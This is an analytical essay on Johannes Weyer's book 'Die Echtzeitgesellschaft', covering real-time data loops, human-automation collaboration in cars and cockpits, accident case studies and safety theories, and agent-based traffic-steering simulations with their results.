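# Johannes Weyer's "Die Echtzeitgesellschaft": smart technology, big data and real-time governance

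## The book and the data loop it describes

*Die Echtzeitgesellschaft* ("The Real-Time Society", 2019), by the German sociologist Johannes Weyer, is about what happens to people, organisations and politics when computers constantly collect data and respond immediately. Its subtitle translates as "How Smart Technology Steers Our Lives". Weyer became professor of the sociology of technology at TU Dortmund in 2002. He studies how people work with highly automated transport systems and how to steer sociotechnical systems, such as road traffic or power supply, which work only through people, organisations and technology together.

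Weyer uses "real-time society" to mean a society in which data are captured and analysed, and decisions made and acted on, almost simultaneously. He notes that computer scientists already design systems that work this way and that economists work out how firms can profit from them. He wants sociology to explain how living and working in real time changes society, and to help shape the result.

The book has seven chapters. The first is on the road to the real-time society, and the second is on technology as a subject for sociology. The third covers people and technology in everyday life, in cars and in cockpits. The fourth covers risk management, with case studies that include the Fukushima nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. The third and fourth chapters together fill just over half of the text. The fifth is on making sociotechnical systems sustainable, the sixth is fourteen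 pages on politics, and the last is a plea for a sociology of the real-time society. Three of the chapters also report computer simulations.

Weyer had been working towards the book for some years. The 2014 edition of *Soziale Netzwerke*, a textbook on social networks that he edited, opens with a chapter on networks in the "mobile real-time society". In May 2016 he gave a public lecture in Wuppertal called *Autonome Technik außer Kontrolle?* ("Autonomous Technology Out of Control?"). He described how data companies can forecast the state of a complex system and the behaviour of individuals, and use those forecasts to steer the system in real time. He also asked whether anyone could still control these developments.

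The book's direct forerunner is *Digitale Transformation und öffentliche Sicherheit* ("Digital Transformation and Public Security"), a study Weyer (2017) wrote for a public-security research forum at the Free University of Berlin. It has much the same structure as the book, and long passages of the book's first chapter repeat it almost word for word. In the study, however, Weyer focused more narrowly on whether power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure would keep working as they became digital.

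### From the steam engine to the smartphone

Weyer's book places the real-time society at the end of a historical sequence. Nineteenth-century industrial society centred on the conflict between capital and labour that Karl Marx described. The steam engine powered its factories, where workers had to adapt to the machine's rhythm. It also powered the railway, which people at the time experienced as a kind of time machine because goods and passengers could now cross in hours distances that had once separated places.

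The knowledge society followed in the mid-twentieth century. Weyer relies for this account on the American sociologist Daniel Bell, who saw services growing while farming and manufacturing became less important. Knowledge became a source of value alongside capital and labour, and information technology spread from production and trade into transport, schools and public administration.

According to Weyer, small networked computers have come to be built into almost everything in the twenty-first century, including the things people use in private life. People and objects are always online and producing data. Data become the raw material of the economy, and the distinctions between planning and acting, autonomy and control, and steering and self-steering begin to blur.

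Weyer calls the real-time society "timeless". A letter once took three or four days each way, so nobody could expect an answer in under about eight days, but people now expect a reply to an e-mail the same day, wherever the recipient is. Yet the exact place and moment of every transaction now matter a great deal, because devices record them and companies can use them. The railway and the global factory had made location less important, but the smartphone makes it important again.

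The real-time society breaks less sharply with the past than the sequence suggests. One of Weyer's main examples is just-in-time production, which he dates to the late twentieth century, in which parts reach the assembly line at the moment workers need them. Firms got rid of their warehouses, which raised output but also removed the slack that had absorbed surprises, so a single fault was more likely to stop everything. He finds the same pattern at Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, where an ever tighter timetable raised productivity and made the network more prone to disruption. Weyer says the real-time society takes such tendencies to an extreme. He sets no threshold, such as a response time or a share of automated decisions, for when a knowledge society becomes a real-time one, so the term is best read as describing a direction of change.

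### The smart door and the loop

Weyer uses the example of a door to explain the mechanism. Sensors detect somebody approaching and turn the event into digital data. A network carries the data to a computer, where algorithms condense them into a pattern, such as that of a known person who may enter the building. The whole process takes a fraction of a second. The owner can set rules that admit certain people only at certain hours or with the right biometric features.

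The data then serve three purposes. The first is automatic control, where the door opens without human intervention. The second is what Weyer calls a *Lagebild*, or situation picture, a constantly updated summary of a system's state, such as how many people are in the building now and how many have come or gone. Such counts used to be available only after a long delay. The third is storage. Investigators can reconstruct who was there on the night of a crime, and the owner can use the same data for quite different purposes, such as advertising.

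Storage fits a little awkwardly into a theory of real time, since an archive is useful because it preserves data. Speed matters for opening the door and counting people. Reusing old data for new purposes is a separate issue, and much of what worries people about digital surveillance concerns this reuse.

The book's third chapter has a section on the "big-data process model", and the 2017 study sets out the steps of a model with that name, which Weyer and colleagues had developed in a research project called ABIDA. It has three stages:

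1. People or machines generate data.
2. Computers analyse the data and find patterns in them.
3. Somebody uses the results to steer individual behaviour or a whole system.

The model is a loop because whatever people and machines do in response becomes the input for the next round.

For the first stage, Weyer compares smart devices with the questionnaires traditionally used in social research. Surveys were slow, often had response rates below 10%, and depended on honest answers. A driver can deny speeding to an interviewer, but a phone or a connected car records the speed and transmits it. Researchers also get data on nearly the whole population instead of a sample. But Weyer notes that the data can have gaps. He leaves his phone at home when he goes to the gym, in case it is stolen, so a health insurer reading his data would miss his exercise.

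The loop also complicates Weyer's description of device data as a record of real behaviour, free of subjective bias. That description may hold for the first round of data. But once a navigation service has sent thousands of drivers down a side street, the next batch of position data partly measures the effect of the service's own advice.

For the second stage, he cites a 2006 experiment in which Nathan Eagle and Alex Pentland analysed data from the mobile devices of a hundred volunteers. They could distinguish people with regular routines from people whose days were chaotic, and identify the structure of the groups the volunteers belonged to. He contrasts this with the failure of Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated the course of influenza from search queries and at first seemed to outperform the official health agency. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues showed that its forecasts had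 repeatedly been wrong, that it had missed some waves of flu entirely, and that it had eventually done worse than the agency. Google published neither its data nor its algorithms, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis, and it kept changing the search engine the estimates depended on. It later stopped publishing the estimates.

When the smart door fails to recognise an employee, the mistake is obvious immediately, but an error in a situation picture of a whole population, like the one from Flu Trends, can go unnoticed for a long time. In the third stage, people may then act on that error.

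Weyer sees the real novelty in that third stage. States have long used data to govern, as with the census, but the figures were often out of date by the time officials published them. Now an intervention can follow the data within minutes. The loop also depends on trust between users and providers. Users may stop supplying data if they doubt that a provider will treat them responsibly, and the provider has to trust that the data are genuine.

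### What metadata give away

Much of the loop relies on metadata, the by-products of electronic communication that show who sent something, from where, to whom and when. In Weyer's historical example, from the First World War, the German military could not decipher the enemy's coded radio messages, but it worked out what the enemy was planning from patterns in who was transmitting, where, when and to whom.

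In the book, Weyer rates such patterns as potentially just as valuable as the content of the messages, while the 2017 study rates them as potentially more valuable. He also writes that they "reliably" gave away the enemy's intentions, a strong claim given that he names no battle or date. The general point does not depend on this story. A digital newspaper needs only the phone's location to show a reader local news from their holiday region. Personalised advertising uses people's searches and clicks to infer what they want. A traffic service can build its situation picture from time stamps and coordinates, without any information about why people are travelling.

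This makes the whole loop easier to run, because a company can predict and influence people without understanding them in any depth.

### Planning and acting at the same time

Weyer borrows a scheme from decision theory in the social sciences to show what the loop does to individuals. Human action typically has five steps: a person analyses the situation, works out the options, chooses one, carries it out and evaluates whether it succeeded. Weyer writes that in real-time systems these steps practically become one.

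Weyer's example is a car journey. A driver with a road atlas compared routes at home and chose one before setting off. Hours or days passed between the planning and the trip, and the atlas could not show whether a motorway had closed in the meantime. A driver with an app can set off before planning a route. The software proposes one and then proposes another when it registers a disruption, so planning continues throughout the journey.

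Weyer traces this back to early humans, who ate what they came across and otherwise went hungry, sometimes for days, which was also life in real time. Planning and acting became separate only when people settled, some ten thousand years ago, and began to breed animals and plants. Later inventions separated them further. A freezer lets a household cook today and eat next month. Railway planners draw up timetables in offices far from the trains, which other people drive. In his view, technology and organisation made planning ahead possible, and digital technology is now partly undoing it.

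The claim that five steps become one needs some care, because in the car all five still take place. The provider's computers analyse the traffic and generate the options, the driver accepts or ignores the suggestion and then drives, and the phone's position data show how the trip is going. The time between the steps has shrunk, and who performs them has also changed. The second change seems more important, since the driver now sees only the options that somebody else's software has selected.

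Weyer writes that people still have to plan, but that the planning now goes mainly into programming the algorithms that guide action from one situation to the next. He adds that nobody knows today what concrete actions this will lead to tomorrow. For example, a programmer decides in advance how the app should weigh a shorter route against a faster one, without knowing which drivers will meet which traffic jam.

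Weyer expects this to bring more flexibility, but also more time pressure and more wrong decisions. In the 2017 study he adds that drivers who rely on the app no longer have a plan of their own to fall back on when the system fails. He thinks it plausible that users with so little warning and time will follow their apps more or less "blindly", but the example of the atlas cannot show whether they do.

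### Acceleration, and what to call the result

Weyer summarises the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa's theory of acceleration, the best-known account of why modern life feels rushed. Rosa argues that modernity rests on growth and acceleration, which brought progress, more choices and more individual autonomy from the Enlightenment to the mid-twentieth century. Since then, people have had to spend enormous energy just to keep up, and life no longer gets better. Technology saves time, but people fill it with more activities until they burn out. Rosa looks for a remedy partly in deliberately slowing down, but mostly in "resonance", his term for recognition, meaning and satisfaction, which he admits he defines loosely.

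Weyer finds this diagnosis gloomy, even dystopian, and in tune with the mood of the day. He does not dispute that life has sped up, and the earlier study cites Rosa for the observation that things can no longer wait. But Rosa asks how a good, self-determined life is possible, while Weyer asks how sociotechnical systems behave under real-time conditions and whether anyone can steer them.

In a later working paper with the same main title as the book, Weyer (2022) makes the difference more precise. He quotes Rosa's idea that the number of actions or experiences per unit of time is rising, and adds that coordination between people also runs in ever shorter cycles. Rosa is measuring how much people do or experience in a given time, while Weyer is measuring the delay between an event and the response to it. These can vary independently. For example, someone who makes one trip a day with a navigation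 app is hardly rushed in Rosa's sense but is still fully part of Weyer's data loop.

In the 2022 paper, Weyer also defends the name "real-time society" when nearly everyone else says "digital". Arguing against the sociologist Armin Nassehi, among others, he draws on Heinrich Popitz, a German sociologist who asked what social change had come with each fundamental technology. From about 6000 BC people used fire to work metal and clay, and the division of labour and the exchange of goods followed. Weyer points out that sociologists speak of exchange societies, not fire societies. Electricity spread to every area of life from the late nineteenth century and helped to even out living standards. In 1953 Helmut Schelsky called the outcome the "levelled middle-class society" rather than naming it after electricity.

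By the same rule, the digital age should be named after its social effect. Weyer suggests that this effect is real-time control, which means intervening in a running system using data about its present state. He ranks it with the organisation, power and politics that Popitz connected with the building of the first cities, around 3000 BC.

The rule is sensible, and it keeps attention on what people do with computers. It is less certain that "real-time" satisfies it. Exchange and a levelled middle class describe relations between people, while real-time control, a phrase from engineering, describes what a technical system makes possible. Weyer proposes the term only as a "possible candidate". To match Popitz's examples, he would have to show how the new control affects relations between those who steer and those who are steered.

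## People, automated machines and the risk of losing control

A navigation app that selects a driver's options already does part of the driver's work. In chapters 3 and 4 of the book, Weyer discusses people who share tasks with machines in this way and organisations that have to cope when such systems fail. The figures and arguments here come from his 2017 study, which covers the same surveys, accidents and safety theories.

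### Technology as a partner in action

Weyer begins with machines that act without waiting for a command, such as spam filters, autopilots and emergency brake assistants. The brake assistant acts before the driver does and brakes at full force, whereas drivers usually brake too gently. Weyer grants that these devices only run programs and cannot choose their own purposes. A parcel drone could not become a hotel porter, as a postman could. Within the limits of their programming, however, they choose between alternatives according to what their sensors register, and he considers it hair-splitting to argue about whether to put "decide" in quotation marks.

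Weyer is interested in how people treat automated machines. He cites Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who concluded that people respond socially to computers, much as they do to other people. Action is "distributed" when a person and a machine together produce the behaviour of a car or an aircraft. If the brake assistant gives a warning but the driver does nothing and the car keeps its speed, an observer can hardly separate the driver's contribution from the assistant's.

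Weyer's group tested this with a simulator called SimHybS, in which a volunteer and an assistance system jointly drove a car on a screen. Each volunteer completed seven runs of about two minutes. They had to complete laps, keep to the speed limits and avoid accidents, and these goals partly conflict. Depending on the run, the system steered, controlled the speed, did all the driving or only gave warnings.

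Volunteers gave a task the same weight whether they or the system performed it, which Weyer takes as evidence that they saw the system as an equal partner. They were supposed to pursue all three goals throughout, but to Weyer's surprise, many assumed that a system that had taken over some of the driving had also taken over some of the goals. A driver might therefore stop watching the speed limit, wrongly believing that this was now the car's job. Two human drivers could clear up that misunderstanding by talking, so the system is only partly comparable to a human partner.

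### What drivers and pilots reported

Research on automation distinguishes too little trust from too much. After a few false alarms, people may switch off a warning system that could save their lives. But if a system almost never fails, they stop checking it and don't notice that this is dangerous. Pilots now mainly supervise the aircraft's systems and rarely get to practise the flying skills they need in an emergency.

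In 2010 Weyer and colleagues surveyed 118 drivers to find out whether they felt they were losing control. Their cars had six assistance systems on average, mostly familiar ones such as anti-lock brakes and navigation. Only 18.3% had adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, and 9.6% had a lane-keeping assistant. Drivers with more systems that take a direct part in driving felt more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Just 15.5% reported occasional or frequent malfunctions. While 64.8% said that the human alone steered cars at the time, only 29.2% expected this to be true in 2020. Weyer concluded that the data did not confirm the fear of losing control.

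The survey does not support a conclusion that strong. It measured how much control drivers felt they had, and a driver who wrongly believes that the car is monitoring the speed limit may feel fully in control. People who like technology felt more in control anyway, and they may also buy cars with more of it. Weyer treats this attitude as much more important than bad experiences with the systems, but the two correlations are almost equally strong (0.326 for attitude and −0.314 for malfunctions).

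The older pilot survey dates from summer 2008, when Weyer's group circulated an online questionnaire with the help of a German pilots' association and obtained 199 usable replies. The pilots had flown 7,254 hours on average, and about three-quarters worked for Lufthansa or Eurowings. The results appeared in English in a working paper, *Can pilots still fly?* (2015), and in Weyer's *Safety Science* article *Confidence in hybrid collaboration* (2016).

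The pilots' trust in working with automatic systems averaged 4.37 on a scale from 1 to 6. Trust was higher among those who saw the systems as equal partners, and among those who had noticed a large change in the division of roles. Pilots who found their aircraft complex trusted the collaboration no less than others, which surprised Weyer most. Nearly all the pilots wanted a human to make the final decision, but this did not lower their trust either. Pilots told him they could hand over control for a time and still keep the right to take it back.

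Weyer found no link between trust and experience. By contrast, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward's earlier survey of Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a large US airline, *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, found that pilots felt more comfortable with automation as they gained experience with it.

Weyer's measure of trust has a problem. Pilots scored higher if they agreed that flying is now mostly routine, that pilots are becoming system managers, or that they feel unprotected without technical support. A pilot could agree with all of this and still distrust the automation. The scale seems closer to a measure of how far automation has changed the job, which may be why scores rise with the perceived change in roles.

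Less than a year after the survey, Air France flight 447 crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off. The co-pilot at the controls kept pulling the nose up until the wings lost lift. Drawing on the official investigation, Weyer writes that flying straight ahead by hand for two minutes would have been enough to prevent the crash. He thinks the crew relied blindly on the computer to prevent dangerous manoeuvres and missed that it had switched to a mode with fewer protections. In his account, the crew's high trust in the computer contributed to a loss of control, although high trust counts in the survey as evidence against one.

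Both surveys are also too old to establish what happens with today's systems. In a more recent paper, Kranich and colleagues describe how cockpit crews shrank from as many as five people to two and say the aviation industry is now discussing even smaller crews. Answers from 2008 can't show how pilots would judge automation if they had no colleague beside them.

### Lost buffers and the collision at Überlingen

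Deutsche Bahn cut slack from its timetable that had given people time to correct mistakes. Slack is tempting to cut because it costs money every day but helps only on bad days. If a train can run five minutes late before it holds up the next one, a four-minute fault affects only one train. Without the slack, each train passes its delay on, and staff have less time to respond. For this reason, Weyer classes the railway as loosely coupled in 1980 and tightly coupled in 2016.

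Before two aircraft collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, on the night of 1 July 2002, there were about 50 seconds to respond. Since the 1960s, controllers on the ground had directed air traffic, and pilots had no independent picture of the traffic around them. After several collisions in the United States in the 1970s, engineers developed TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The TCAS units on two aircraft coordinate with each other to propose complementary manoeuvres, but they do not coordinate with the controller.

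Both aircraft had TCAS. As they approached each other, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb, while the controller ordered them to descend. American practice was to follow TCAS and ignore the controller, assuming that TCAS became active only if the controller had missed something. Russian practice gave the controller priority, because only the controller could see the whole airspace and some aircraft carried no TCAS. International rules at the time allowed this. The Russian crew descended, and so did the other aircraft, following its own TCAS.

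The machine worked as designed, and the crew followed an accepted rule. Weyer lists human errors and failures at the Swiss air traffic control company Skyguide, but he sees the deeper cause in how international airspace was organised. Regulators had added a decentralised safety system to a centralised one without connecting the two. Pilots once had to judge whether another aircraft was on a collision course, and automation replaced this with the harder decision of which of two warning systems to believe.

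### Three theories of safety

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power plants, will sooner or later have accidents, however well people run them. Their processes feed back into each other in ways that operators cannot foresee, and faults spread quickly because there is no slack. Perrow recommended fundamentally redesigning such systems or giving them up.

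Weyer rejects Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". He finds its categories vague and its reasoning circular, since Perrow identified risky systems largely by studying accidents that had already happened. Perrow also judged industries as a whole. Under his scheme, nuclear weapons should be more dangerous than mines, but accident statistics show the reverse.

Todd LaPorte and Gene Rochlin studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which run complex, tightly coupled systems such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers with almost no disasters. Staff follow a strict hierarchy in routine work, but under peak load decisions pass to whoever has the expertise, and in an emergency everyone takes up a rehearsed role. They recommend putting safety first, training constantly and leaving people room to improvise. This contradicts Perrow, because it implies that a good organisation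 can make a dangerous system safe. Weyer objects that the theory does not explain how staff know which of these three modes they are in, or what happens in an emergency that nobody has rehearsed.

He also cites Shrivastava and colleagues, who point out that neither side can be proved wrong. If a complex system avoids accidents, Perrow's supporters can say that it was not complex enough. If a high-reliability organisation has an accident, the other side can say that it had stopped being highly reliable.

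Weyer prefers STAMP, an approach by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson and colleagues that treats accidents as failures of control. It starts from safety constraints, such as keeping the power off while a crew inspects a transformer. Each level, from lawmakers through management to operators, has to enforce such constraints on the level below and needs accurate information back from it. A broken part leads to an accident only when these controls fail to contain the fault. Leveson recommends modelling a particular organisation's control structure and simulating it to look for weak points, as her group did for NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

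This approach avoids judging entire industries, as Perrow does. Leveson also doubts that innovative companies can learn much from aircraft carriers, whose basic technology has changed little in fifty years. STAMP describes Überlingen well. The constraint was to keep the aircraft apart, and a human controller and an automatic one each acted to enforce it without information about what the other was doing. But STAMP is also open to the charge of being irrefutable, since an investigator can say after any accident that control was inadequate. Its advantage is practical, because it gives engineers something to check before an accident happens.

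Weyer also blames poor organisation for his remaining cases, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion of 2010 and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. He uses Fukushima against Perrow, arguing that the operators had two days to restore cooling before the meltdown on 13 March. This evidence is weak because the hydrogen that blew up the first reactor building on 12 March came from fuel that had already overheated, so the operators had much less time.

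### Steering traffic to a football match

Weyer's group followed Leveson's advice to model a particular system. Their model, SUMO-S, simulates the traffic around Dortmund's football stadium before a match. It is agent-based, which means that each simulated driver makes individual decisions and the overall traffic emerges from their interaction. The drivers range from compliant ones, who follow any advice, to stubborn ones, who stick to their plans.

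The researchers compared hard control, which closes roads, with soft control, which only displays recommendations, and with drivers coordinating among themselves. They combined these with four mixtures of drivers and ran each of the twelve combinations 500 times. One of their measures was how much speeds fluctuated at bottlenecks, where a lower score means steadier traffic:

| | All compliant | Realistic mix | More compliant | More stubborn |
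|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard control | 5.858 | 8.011 | 9.340 | 9.308 |
| Soft control | 6.301 | 10.187 | 5.820 | 9.591 |
| Self-coordination | 8.500 | 10.064 | 10.181 | 10.603 |

Weyer had expected self-coordination to do better, given the enthusiasm for self-organisation in the literature. He stresses that soft control succeeded when more drivers than usual were compliant, a combination that also did best on total time and average journey time. In the realistic mix, however, soft control did slightly worse on this measure than no central control, and hard control was clearly best. Oddly, hard control worked less well when more drivers were compliant than in the realistic mix.

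The experiments covered an ordinary match day and did not test how the system would cope with an accident or another crisis, so they provide little evidence about the emergencies discussed in the rest of the chapter. Weyer also cautions that results from one stadium are hard to generalise, which is why his group made its next simulator, SimCo, more abstract.

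## Who steers: platforms, algorithms and the state

In the football simulation, Weyer's group defined good traffic and gave the central controller its tools. On real roads, companies such as TomTom and Google hold the position data and choose which routes to recommend. Chapters 5 and 6 of the book discuss how anyone can steer systems like road traffic, and what governments can still do.

In the introduction to the book, Weyer lists steering and regulation last among his themes, after how people work with machines and how organisations manage risk. He had already set out much of the argument in the 2017 study, and he developed it further in the 2022 working paper.

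### Steering people who can refuse

In the 2017 study, Weyer complains that the debate about big data has focused on privacy and data abuse. He thinks these worries are justified, but that it would be negligent to overlook real-time control, which a company can exercise without breaking any law.

His main example is again the navigation app, whose suggestions drivers can follow or ignore. Thousands of these decisions together change the traffic and sometimes cause an unintended jam. The provider's traffic centre then responds with new suggestions.

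In the 2022 paper, Weyer calls this guided self-steering and describes it as a mixture of market and hierarchy. People make their own decisions, as in a market, while a central body pursues a goal for the whole system, as in a hierarchy, but does so by changing the information or conditions people face. The traffic centre doesn't need to control every component in detail, as economic planners once tried to do. In 2017 he wrote that political scientists had considered such a combination almost unthinkable.

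Drivers keep their freedom to choose, but Weyer concedes that they have less room for manoeuvre. According to Research Outreach's *Real-time societies* (2020), a feature article produced with Weyer's team, users with local knowledge can still plan for themselves, while others may come to depend on the system.

Weyer assumes that the traffic centre aims for the best result for the whole road network. A public authority might do so, but a company that sells navigation has good reason to get its own customers home quickly, even if this harms residents or drivers who use another service. His description of the mechanism holds in either case, but whether the result is good for everyone depends on who runs the centre.

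Under plans for "smart" power grids, the same data could support much harsher control. Wind and solar power replace a few large power stations with many small producers, so some planners want consumption to follow production. The grid operator could disconnect individual households or producers to prevent a blackout. Weyer finds this surprisingly hard and centralised. The German energy industry association proposes a more flexible system with three phases: the market runs the grid in the green phase, participants negotiate in the yellow phase, and central control takes over in the red phase.

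Weyer also uses the term "guided self-steering" somewhat loosely. In 2022 he lists driving bans alongside navigation advice and city tolls as ways of guiding people's self-steering, although elsewhere he classes bans as hard control. A ban removes an option, so the term fits navigation advice much better.

### What Weyer claims about companies and democracy

Weyer writes in 2017 that no state, however powerful, can control a company like Google in detail. Officials do not know enough about its internal structures and lack the skills to check the relevant processes, which also run too fast and involve too much data. Governments used to operate critical infrastructure themselves, but he thinks their main job in deregulated markets is to coordinate and moderate what others do.

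Weyer says that well-organised groups in modern societies generally resist detailed control, and Google is his most vivid example. His claim is more about the limits of government than about the special power of platforms, and he mostly asks how a government can influence them. The Stuttgart sociologist Ulrich Dolata (2020) attributes considerably more power to the companies. He argues that during the 2010s the leading internet companies became the decisive actors in shaping and regulating the internet, setting rules for others and organising whole markets.

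Weyer is cautious about how algorithms will affect democracy. The introduction to the 2017 study says in a single sentence, citing a 2015 newspaper article, that if algorithms make decisions, this "could" tend to erode politics and replace it with an "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. In the chapter on politics, he concludes that the consequences are not yet foreseeable. In the 2020 feature, he still leaves open whether "stubborn algorithms" will govern society and get out of control or whether people will find ways to cope.

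Weyer is firmer about individual freedom, arguing that a logic of control from the military and logistics is spreading into private life, where it threatens the balance between autonomy and control on which a free society depends. He also expects the old methods of government to work less well. These are serious concerns, but he offers no evidence that parliaments, elections or courts have become weaker, so "erosion of democracy" would overstate his case.

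### Influence without command

Some sociologists doubt that governments can steer modern societies at all. The best known is Niklas Luhmann, who described politics, the economy, science and other fields as closed systems that each follow their own rules and cannot intervene in one another. Weyer accepts that such systems are autonomous, but he thinks modern societies are damaging themselves too badly to wait.

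Weyer builds instead on Helmut Willke, another systems theorist, who proposed in the 1980s that governments should change a system's surroundings to give it an incentive to change itself. In 2022, Weyer acknowledges that Willke had already named this form of steering. Digital technology adds speed, since a traffic centre can adjust the surroundings every few minutes.

Weyer's "model of multiple social systems" sets out how this influence works. He illustrates it with a German debate from 2018 about making local public transport free:

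1. Politicians abolish fares.
2. The change becomes one of the conditions under which people decide how to travel.
3. People decide for themselves, and their combined decisions produce a certain level of emissions.
4. That result becomes a condition for the politicians' next decision.

Travellers and politicians influence each other, but neither side commands the other. Many systems try to shape one another's surroundings, and none is a privileged "helmsman". This helps explain why well-meant policies fail, since their effects depend on the decisions of people with their own aims.

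The model is less helpful for understanding power. Weyer leaves the question of whether some systems end up above others to empirical research. In the model, a town council and a company that supplies route advice to millions of drivers are therefore the same kind of thing. To capture Dolata's claim, the model would need to include the reason one side can change the other's conditions so much more easily than the reverse.

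Weyer analyses slower change, over decades, with the multi-level model developed by Arie Rip, Frank Geels and others. In this model, a "regime" is an established arrangement, such as travel by petrol car, and includes the technology, the industry, people's habits and the rules that support it. New technologies develop in protected niches. They can replace a regime if they gain momentum while it is already weak and under outside pressure, such as concern about the climate.

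Governments may also have to dismantle the old regime, as Germany did with nuclear power. Weyer and his colleagues looked for evidence of this in car travel and found some signs of weakening but no imminent collapse. National policy in Germany, France and Britain still favoured the combustion engine, and only the European Union was pushing increasingly hard for change.

### Intelligent regulation

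Weyer proposes controlling Google through "intelligent" regulation, meaning rules that make it in a company's own interest to do what society wants. His model is how the SEC, the American stock market regulator, deals with corruption. The SEC imposes draconian penalties on companies caught in corruption rather than trying to prevent every bribe. The penalties are much lower if there is proof that the company did everything possible to prevent the offence. Companies therefore have a strong reason to write internal rules and make their staff follow them.

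Weyer proposes the same arrangement for the misuse of private data. States, preferably acting together, would threaten very heavy penalties but treat a company leniently if it had enforced the highest standards of data protection. The company would also risk its reputation and the trust that keeps users supplying data. Weyer dismisses a rival proposal for joint regulation by state and society as somewhat "toothless" because it includes no threat of penalties.

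The proposal deals sensibly with the state's lack of inside knowledge by making the company, which has that knowledge, responsible for the detailed checks. But somebody still has to discover the misuse, and a regulator still needs enough expertise to tell real internal controls from rules written for show.

A larger problem is that the proposal covers data abuse, a topic that Weyer says has distracted people from real-time control. A navigation company that sends thousands of cars down a residential street may have handled the drivers' data properly. The threatened penalties would then not apply, even though the residents have a reasonable complaint.

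Bribery is also an easy case because nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong, whereas people disagree about whether a faster journey for commuters is worth more than a quiet street. In a footnote to the 2017 study, Weyer sets aside the question of which goals have political agreement. That omission hardly matters for bribery, but it leaves out much of the politics of traffic.

### A simulated city

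Weyer's group built SimCo to find out whether steering works in practice. It is agent-based like the football model, but it uses an abstract network of points, such as homes, workplaces and stops, connected by roads and cycle paths. Each simulated traveller has a few tasks, such as taking the children to kindergarten, going to work and shopping, and chooses between car, bicycle and public transport. Every trip costs money, takes up space and may cause emissions, so the next traveller faces a slightly different situation.

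The researchers used data from Dortmund and a survey of 506 people, whom they sorted into five types:

| Type | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Indifferent, with no clear preference | 31% |
| Pragmatic, mainly wanting to arrive quickly | 24% |
| Environmentally aware | 24% |
| Thrifty, looking almost only at the price | 11% |
| Comfort-oriented | 10% |

The survey also asked how likely people thought each means of transport was to meet such aims. Simulated travellers then choose whatever seems best by their own standards, though habits and incomplete knowledge can lead them to choose badly.

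The version of SimCo that Weyer described in 2017 simulated only the travellers and the network's manager. Companies and politicians were planned but not yet included, and the researchers supplied political decisions themselves. *The “SimCo” Simulator as a TA Tool* (Adelt and Hoffmann 2017) likewise describes testing measures against "politically defined objectives". The 2022 paper also leaves out the political process. SimCo can therefore indicate whether a measure changes how people travel, but not whether a council would adopt it or who has the right to set the goal.

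#### Tolls against bans

Adelt, Weyer and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation of the Governance of Complex Systems (SimCo)*, compared unsteered traffic with soft control, hard control and a combination of the two. Soft control made driving more expensive when traffic or pollution exceeded a set limit. Hard control banned cars from particular places for a time. The results show how the simulated population travelled and how close average daily emissions came to the limit:

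| | No steering | Soft control | Hard control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 62.5% | 37.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| Bicycle | 31.6% | 46.0% | 41.4% | 49.9% |
| Public transport | 5.9% | 16.5% | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Emissions, as a share of the limit | 18.0% | 12.8% | 15.6% | 12.9% |

Soft control reduced car use by 25 percentage points and hard control by about 10. Even comfort-oriented travellers soon changed their behaviour when driving became more expensive. Weyer concludes that governments can achieve a great deal without bans. Adelt and colleagues say more cautiously that soft control "may be the best strategy".

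The careful wording is better because the outcome depends on how high the toll is and how far the bans extend. A low toll could easily do less than a wide ban. In the football simulation, hard control did best with the realistic mix of drivers, so the group's experiments do not consistently favour soft control. Weyer also breaks the results down by people's preferences, not their income. A toll leaves everyone a choice in principle, but the choice is much easier for people who can afford to pay.

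#### Free buses and comfortable bicycles

Marlon Philipp and Fabian Adelt (2018) tested cheaper public transport, more cycle paths, a city toll, a lower speed limit and more comfortable cycling. They kept each measure fixed during a run and strengthened it step by step from one run to the next. Weyer reports their results in the 2022 paper.

Even free public transport did not cut emissions. Neither drivers nor cyclists switched to it, according to Weyer because the saving was too small to change their routines. Increasing the number of cycle paths from three to 27, at the expense of roads for cars, did not help either. Lowering the speed limit by 10% clearly reduced emissions but made the travellers less satisfied. The toll reduced emissions more gradually and caused less dissatisfaction.

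Making cycling 10% more comfortable worked about as well as the lower speed limit, and satisfaction rose. People who already liked cycling but found it uncomfortable or risky switched. Further increases changed little until comfort had risen by 90%, when committed drivers switched too. Weyer admits that a 90% increase would take something like powerful electric bicycles on covered paths.

Together with the toll experiment, this suggests that making driving more expensive moves people onto buses and trains more effectively than free fares do. Weyer also recommends priority at traffic lights, guarded parking and charging points as cheap ways to make cycling more comfortable. The cycling result needs more caution, because the researchers only raised the comfort value in the program and did not test whether any of these improvements would raise real cyclists' comfort by 10%.

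The indicator of public acceptance is also weak. It is the average benefit simulated travellers get from their trips, and its plotted values differ by at most about 7% across all five measures (14.2 to 15.2). Real people may also oppose a policy that benefits them or support one that slows them down.

#### Putting political goals into the navigation system

Julius Konrad and colleagues (2020) tested real-time control itself, after the book had appeared. Travellers in SimCo normally respond to current conditions, so the researchers had to make the program worse to imitate the days of the road atlas, when people followed a fixed plan. They compared this with present-day navigation and with a future version in which navigation companies give a lower priority to routes that politicians want to keep clear, for example through city centres. Weyer reports these changes from ordinary unsteered traffic:

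| | Fixed plans | Real-time routing | Routing with political goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers in jams (points) | +27.9 | −13.6 | −10.7 |
| Car share (points) | +22.8 | +9.4 | +9.5 |
| Emissions (points, relative to limit) | +14.7 | +2.1 | +2.9 |
| Destinations reached | −32.6% | +0.6% | −1.8% |
| Satisfaction | +3.7% | +1.8% | +0.8% |

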